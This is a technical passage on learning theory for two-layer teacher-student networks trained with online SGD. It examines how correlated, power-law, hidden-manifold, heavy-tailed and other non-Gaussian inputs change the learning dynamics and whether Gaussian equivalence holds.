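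When the weights are spread out, non-Gaussian inputs give the same equations of motion as Gaussian inputs, but the random motion around an unstable fixed point can still differ. Gheissari and Jagannath show this for a teacher whose activation function combines x² − 1 and x³ − 3x and whose weights are all equal. If the inputs have a skewed distribution, the teacher's field is slightly skewed too, which adds a drift of order 1/√N to the overlaps. This drift disappears from the equations as N grows, but a random student's initial overlap with the teacher is also of order 1/√N, so the drift can affect how the student escapes from its starting point.

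### Correlated Gaussian inputs

Now let the inputs be Gaussian with covariance matrix Ω. The fields are exactly Gaussian at any N, but their covariances are weighted overlaps such as $w_i^{\mathsf T}\Omega w^*_n/N$. Define a whole family of these:

$$R^{[l]}_{in}=\frac{w_i^{\mathsf T}\Omega^l w^*_n}{N},\qquad Q^{[l]}_{ik}=\frac{w_i^{\mathsf T}\Omega^l w_k}{N},\qquad T^{[l]}_{nm}=\frac{w_n^{*\mathsf T}\Omega^l w^*_m}{N}.$$

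The error formula keeps its form, with $R^{[1]}$, $Q^{[1]}$ and $T^{[1]}$ in place of R, Q and T. The equations of motion change more. On average, an example now moves the student's vectors along $\Omega w_k$ and $\Omega w^*_n$, so at small learning rates

$$\frac{dR^{[l]}}{dt}=-\big(A\,R^{[l+1]}+B\,T^{[l+1]}\big),$$

where A and B are the tables of loss derivatives from before, taken with respect to $Q^{[1]}$ and $R^{[1]}$. The rate of $R^{[1]}$ contains $R^{[2]}$, the rate of $R^{[2]}$ contains $R^{[3]}$, and so on, much as powers of the training inputs' covariance kept appearing when examples repeated.

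For the overlaps with l = 1, the entries of the overlap Gram matrix G are overlaps with l = 2. These l = 2 overlaps are loss-invisible, meaning that they do not change the loss, but they determine how fast the student learns.

The hierarchy of overlaps ends if Ω has only L distinct eigenvalues, because $\Omega^L$ is then a linear combination of lower powers. For K = M = 2, there are 70 changing overlaps when L = 10, compared with seven when L = 1. Yoshida and Okada derived the hierarchy in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* and studied it for one and two distinct eigenvalues.

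### Power-law spectra

The covariance matrices of many real data sets have eigenvalues that fall off roughly as a power law. In *Analyzing neural scaling laws in two-layer networks with power-law data spectra*, Worschech and Rosenow (2024) therefore studied Gaussian inputs whose covariance matrix has L distinct eigenvalues, proportional to $l^{-(1+\beta)}$ for l from 1 to L. The eigenvalues average 1, and each occurs N/L times.

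With K = M = 2, N = 1,024, β = 1 and η = 0.1, the shape of the error curve depends on L. For uncorrelated inputs (L = 1), the error has the usual plateau and then decays exponentially. As L increases, the plateau shortens and eventually disappears, but the final decay becomes slower.

Their formula for the escape from the plateau explains the first change. If the teacher's weighted overlaps $T^{[1]}$ and $T^{[2]}$ are diagonal, the escape time equals that for uncorrelated inputs divided by the mean of the squared eigenvalues. For β = 1, this mean is 1.4 for L = 2, 3.7 for L = 8 and 13 for L = 32. Differences between teacher units affect the labels most along high-variance directions, so the gradient that separates the student units is larger there.

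A single linear unit shows why the decay slows down. If the student starts with almost no weight and η is small, its average error is

$$\epsilon_g=\frac{1}{2L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\omega_l\,e^{-2\eta\,\omega_l\alpha},$$

where $\omega_l$ are the eigenvalues. By learning time α, the student has learned the directions whose eigenvalues exceed about 1/(2ηα). The number of such eigenvalues grows as $\alpha^{1/(1+\beta)}$, and the variance in the remaining directions falls as that number to the power −β. The error therefore falls as

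$$\epsilon_g\propto\alpha^{-\beta/(1+\beta)}$$

until the student reaches the smallest eigenvalues, after which the decay is exponential. For β = 1, a tenfold reduction in error takes 100 times as many examples.

Nonlinear students follow the same law late in training. Simulated erf committees with K = M = 40 and N = L = 512 had error curves with this exponent. Worschech and Rosenow also plotted overlaps on the plateau, but they computed these by solving the differential equations, so they compared only the error with simulated networks.

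Randomness also matters more when L is as large as N. For β = 1, a single direction then carries about 61% of the total variance. The teacher's weighted overlaps vary from one random teacher to the next no matter how large N is, so the height and length of the plateau vary too. The ratio $|x|^2/N$, which the derivation for uncorrelated inputs replaces with 1, also fluctuates strongly, and this affects the η² term.

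If the number of distinct eigenvalues grows with N, no finite list of weighted overlaps is complete in the limit. *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (Braun, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) treats this case for phase retrieval, the task of recovering a vector from the squares of its fields. Two variables describe the learning when inputs are uncorrelated, but a power-law spectrum requires an infinite hierarchy of coupled equations. Braun and colleagues reduce this hierarchy to a tractable form with three phases. The student quickly escapes from its low initial alignment, then its main statistics converge slowly, and finally it learns the low-variance directions. Their experiments confirmed the phases and the predicted error exponents.

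Networks with several units are easier to analyze when the input covariance is simpler. *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment* (2026) studies networks of squared units under a spiked covariance, in which a few directions have extra variance. It finds that spectral updates of the gradient matrix, similar to Muon's, speed up learning.

### The hidden manifold model

Correlated Gaussian inputs still do not capture the fact that most settings of an image's pixels do not look like a picture of anything. MNIST digits have 784 pixels but are estimated to vary in only about 14 independent ways. For CIFAR10, whose small colour photographs have 3,072 pixel values each, the estimate is about 35.

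Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, built a solvable model with this property, the hidden manifold model. It produces an example in three steps:

1. Draw D independent standard normal numbers, the latent variables c.
2. Mix them with a fixed N × D feature matrix F and apply a function f to each result, which gives the input $x_i=f(u_i)$ with $u_i=(Fc)_i/\sqrt D$.
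3. Compute the label by applying the teacher to c instead of x.

The last step reflects the idea that the label of a photograph depends on what it shows and not on every pixel. The student's only input is x. The analysis takes N and D to infinity with D/N fixed.

The inputs are correlated and can be far from Gaussian. If f is the sign function, for example, every input is +1 or −1. Yet the student's and teacher's fields are jointly Gaussian in the limit, provided that the student's weights do not align too closely with the columns of F. Goldt and colleagues call this the Gaussian equivalence property. As far as the fields are concerned, we can replace the inputs with

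$$x_i\;\to\; b\,u_i+\sqrt{c_f-b^2}\;z_i,\qquad b=\langle u f(u)\rangle,\quad c_f=\langle f(u)^2\rangle,$$

where $z_i$ is independent standard normal noise, u is a standard normal variable, and f has mean zero. The first term is the best linear approximation to f. The rest of f is a deterministic function of the latent variables, but it acts like noise because its values at different inputs are almost uncorrelated. For the sign function, b² = 2/π, so 64% of each input's variance is linear signal and 36% acts as noise.

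The covariances of the fields also change. With the projected student vector $s_i=F^{\mathsf T}w_i/\sqrt N$, which has D entries, and with the teacher's vectors having D entries too,

$$Q_{ik}=(c_f-b^2)\frac{w_i\cdot w_k}{N}+b^2\,\frac{s_i\cdot s_k}{D},\qquad R_{in}=b\,\frac{s_i\cdot w^*_n}{D}.$$

The student and teacher weight vectors have different dimensions, so R is no longer their direct inner product. To close the equations, Goldt and colleagues split R and $s_i\cdot s_k/D$ into contributions from each eigenvalue of $F^{\mathsf T}F/N$ and track all of them. Each overlap is then the integral of a function of the eigenvalue. For small D/N and a random F, these functions are nearly flat at the end of training, and ordinary equations for a few variables are enough to find the final error.

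In this model, the student units specialise much as they do with uncorrelated inputs. However, the error does not go to zero even with K = M and noiseless labels, because the inputs are a noisy view of the latent variables. For the sign function and small D/N, the best linear estimate of a teacher field leaves about 0.57 D/N of its variance unexplained, or 1% at MNIST's estimated ratio of 14/784. This is consistent with Goldt and colleagues' findings that the final error rises with D/N and hardly depends on the learning rate η. With noisy labels and uncorrelated inputs, by contrast, the final error is proportional to η when η is small.

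### The Gaussian equivalence theorem

Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, put this property on a rigorous footing for inputs $x_i=f(a_i\cdot c)$, where each $a_i$ is a fixed vector of length 1. They bound the distance between the true distribution of the fields and a Gaussian with the same means and covariances. The bound goes to zero as N grows under these conditions:

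- f is smooth, or at least has a bounded slope.
- The student's individual weights stay bounded.
- The student's weight vectors avoid the few directions in which the dependencies between inputs add up.
- The sum of $(a_i\cdot a_j)^4$ over all pairs of different inputs is much smaller than √N.

The third condition matters for generators that use ReLU, because ReLU's quadratic part makes all the inputs rise and fall together with the squared length of c. A student whose weights have a large sum picks up this shared fluctuation. Odd functions have no quadratic part, so they do not cause it.

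The fourth condition allows small groups of inputs to be strongly correlated, but images probably violate it. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR10-sized image had a correlation of 0.9 with just one other before f acts, the sum would already be about 2,000, whereas √N is 55. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the fields may still be Gaussian, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

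The theorem also takes the weights as given, whereas training adapts them to the inputs. Goldt and colleagues conjecture that the fields nevertheless stay Gaussian throughout online SGD, even with deep generators, if the teacher's weights are random and the inputs are weakly correlated. Gheissari and Jagannath proved a version of this for inputs with independent components, over a number of steps proportional to N ln N and as long as the weights stay bounded. That proof does not cover image generators, whose pixels are not independent, so the evidence for them is numerical.

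If the conjecture holds, the generator enters the equations of motion only through two covariance matrices, one among the inputs and one between the inputs and the latent variables. A deep generator has no simple formula for these, but one can estimate them from samples. The student-student overlaps then take the form

$$Q_{ik}(\alpha)=\int \omega\;q_{ik}(\omega,\alpha)\,d\mu(\omega),$$

where μ is the distribution of the eigenvalues ω of the input covariance, and $q_{ik}(\omega,\alpha)$ obeys an equation of its own. R has a similar form.

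### Tests with generated and real images

The table lists the comparisons between theory and simulation. In the first five rows, the student and teacher each have two erf units, η is 0.2, and the simulation is a single run of online SGD.

| Inputs | N | D | What the comparison tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden manifold, random F | 10,000 | 100 | Error curve, overlaps and output weights |
| Hidden manifold, F a Hadamard matrix (entries ±1, orthogonal rows) | 1,023 | 1,023 | Error curve |
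| One-layer generator, random weights | 8,000 | 800 | Error curve and overlaps |
| Five-layer convolutional generator, random weights | 3,072 | 100 | Error curve and overlaps |
| realNVP generator trained on CIFAR10 | 3,072 | 3,072 | Error curve and overlaps |
| Convolutional generator trained on CIFAR100 | – | – | Final error of logistic regression on random features |

Theory and simulation agreed closely in every row. In the one-layer test, f was the sign function, which jumps at zero and so does not strictly satisfy the theorem's smoothness condition.

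The most demanding test uses realNVP, a network with 6.3 million weights that was trained on photographs and turns noise into images through a series of invertible steps. The overlaps themselves followed the equations, so the agreement does not depend on errors cancelling in the loss. But the labels came from a teacher with random weights acting on the latent variables, which has no particular relation to non-Gaussian features of the images, such as edges. The label of a real photograph may depend on those features.

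In an earlier test, reported in their 2019 paper on SGD dynamics, Goldt and colleagues replaced the Gaussian inputs of a committee machine with MNIST digits and kept the teacher's labels. They used M = 4, η = 0.1 and label noise of standard deviation 0.1. The curve of final error against the number of surplus student units agreed well with one for Gaussian inputs and a data set of the same size.

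This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final error is insensitive to correlations. When a linear student learns from noisy labels with a small learning rate, noise increases its squared weight error along an input direction with variance ω at a rate of η²σ²ω, while the gradient reduces that error at a rate of 2ηω times its size. The variance ω cancels, so the squared weight error settles at ησ²/2 in every direction. The final generalisation error is therefore ησ²/4 times the average input variance, whatever the shape of the spectrum. The learning curves could still have differed greatly before that point, but the check did not include them or the overlaps.

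Worschech and Rosenow followed the whole error curve on CIFAR-5m, a large set of artificial images that resemble CIFAR10, with N = 1,024 and labels from a linear teacher. They estimated β ≈ 0.3, for which 100 times as many examples reduce the error only about threefold, and compared the error curves with a formula that uses the measured spectrum. Student and teacher were both linear, so at small learning rates the average error depends only on the covariance of the inputs. The comparison therefore tests how the formula treats correlations, but not the assumption that the fields are Gaussian.

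With the images' own labels there is no known teacher, so experiments can only be compared with the theory qualitatively, without a predicted curve or teacher overlaps. In the hidden manifold paper, Goldt and colleagues trained erf students of different sizes to separate odd from even MNIST digits. All of them first reached about the error of a student with one hidden unit, and the larger ones stayed there for a while before improving further. The hidden manifold model produces the same pattern, and so did training on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10. This suggests that the plateau before specialisation also occurs with real images and labels.

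In the same paper, Goldt and colleagues trained 100 networks from different starting weights on CIFAR10 for one pass and counted how often each image ended up correctly classified, which the average error curve does not show. Some images were classified correctly nearly every time and others almost never. Structured inputs of the form f(Fc) with teacher labels also had such easy and hard examples, but independent Gaussian inputs did not.

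### Signals beyond the covariance

Most directions in the input space give nearly Gaussian fields, even when the data are strongly non-Gaussian. But training does not pick a direction at random, and some tasks require it to find a direction whose field is not nearly Gaussian.

A student can be trained to distinguish pure Gaussian noise from inputs that are standard Gaussian except along one direction, where the component is +1 or −1. Both kinds of input have mean 0 and the same covariance, so replacing them with matching Gaussians makes them identical and wrongly implies that no student can learn the task. On the non-Gaussian inputs, a student vector whose angle with the special direction has cosine m produces a field with excess kurtosis −2m⁴. This is negligible at a random start, about −2/N², but reaches −2 when the student has found the direction. Because the signal is of fourth order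 in m, the earlier count of $N^{k-1}$ examples for exponent k implies that online SGD needs about N³ examples to find the direction.

Images contain information of this kind. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, whose phases determine where they line up to form edges. If the statistics are the same everywhere in the image, the amplitudes of the waves determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and the phases affect only higher-order statistics. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) proves that when the inputs are uncorrelated, online SGD needs on the order of N³ examples to begin recovering information carried only by the phases. For N = 1,000, that is a billion examples, up to a constant factor.

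The same paper shows that with a power-law spectrum, a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than N can be enough. In its experiments, shallow and deep convolutional networks also recovered phase information faster. The covariance thus affects how quickly a network learns from statistics that the covariance does not contain. A theory that keeps only the covariance would miss those statistics, and a theory that assumes non-Gaussian but uncorrelated inputs would greatly overestimate the number of examples needed.

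A Gaussian theory can also match a learning curve early in training but fail to predict it later. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that networks first classify their inputs using means and covariances, and depend on higher-order statistics only later. For deep networks trained on CIFAR10, they measured classification accuracy during training, not overlaps.

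### Mixtures of classes and heavy tails

Inputs that fall into classes cause a simpler failure. Suppose the inputs form two equally large Gaussian clusters centred at opposite points. A student's field is then +m or −m plus Gaussian noise of variance q, where m measures the overlap of the student's vector with the cluster centre. Its excess kurtosis is −2m⁴/(m² + q)², or −0.5 when m² = q. A single Gaussian with the same variance fits this field badly, and the fit worsens as the student learns to separate the clusters.

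The remedy is to use one Gaussian per class. The variables then also include the overlaps with the class centres, and each average in the equations becomes a weighted sum over classes. Gheissari and Jagannath prove that the resulting equations also hold for non-Gaussian clusters, if the inputs are independent within each class and neither the centres nor the initial weights are concentrated on a few inputs. Pixels are not independent within a class of photographs, so the proof does not apply to photographs.

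The same theorem excludes inputs with very heavy tails, which occasionally take extreme values. For logistic regression, it requires the inputs to have 24 finite moments. Gheissari and Jagannath do not expect this number to be the best possible, and for a linear unit we can find the real requirement. If the inputs are independent with fourth moment $m_4=\langle x_a^4\rangle$, the average error falls only for learning rates below

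$$\eta=\frac{2N}{N-1+m_4}.$$

For Gaussian inputs, $m_4$ is 3, which gives the earlier limit of 2N/(N + 2). Inputs that are zero 99.9% of the time and ±√1000 otherwise still have variance 1, but their $m_4$ is 1,000, and at N = 784 the limit drops from almost 2 to 0.88. As N grows with $m_4$ fixed, the limit approaches 2. If $m_4$ is infinite, the average error is infinite after a single step at any learning rate, although a typical run may still go well.

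### A partly Gaussian replacement

Gaussian equivalence can fail even when the inputs are Gaussian, if the trained weights act on a nonlinear function of them. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied random feature models, in which the hidden weights are random and fixed and only the output weights are trained. Earlier work had shown that one can replace the hidden units' outputs with Gaussian variables when the numbers of units and examples are both proportional to N. Wen and colleagues let both grow as N², so that the network can learn quadratic functions of the input.

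The replacement then fails if the labels depend on only a few directions. Suppose the label is a quadratic function of one field ρ. The trained network's output contains a strongly skewed term proportional to ρ² − 1, plus a nearly Gaussian part. A Gaussian replacement has the right mean and covariance but lacks this skew.

Whether the wrong shape affects the error depends on the loss. Wen and colleagues trained with either the squared loss or the hinge loss, which is common in classification, and measured the test error as either a squared error or the fraction of misclassified examples. When the labels depended on one direction, the Gaussian prediction was correct only if the training loss and the test error were both squared, because a squared error involves only means and covariances. The prediction was correct in all four combinations when the labels came from a random polynomial spread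 over all directions. The Gaussian model makes identical predictions for the two kinds of label, so its predictions don't indicate which case applies.

They fix this by keeping the exact distribution of the few fields that determine the label and replacing only the remaining directions with Gaussian variables. The model stays solvable, and its predictions matched simulations with N = 50 where the fully Gaussian version failed. These comparisons cover training and test errors at the end of training. To describe learning dynamics, the model would also have to track how the student's overlap with the non-Gaussian part changes over time.
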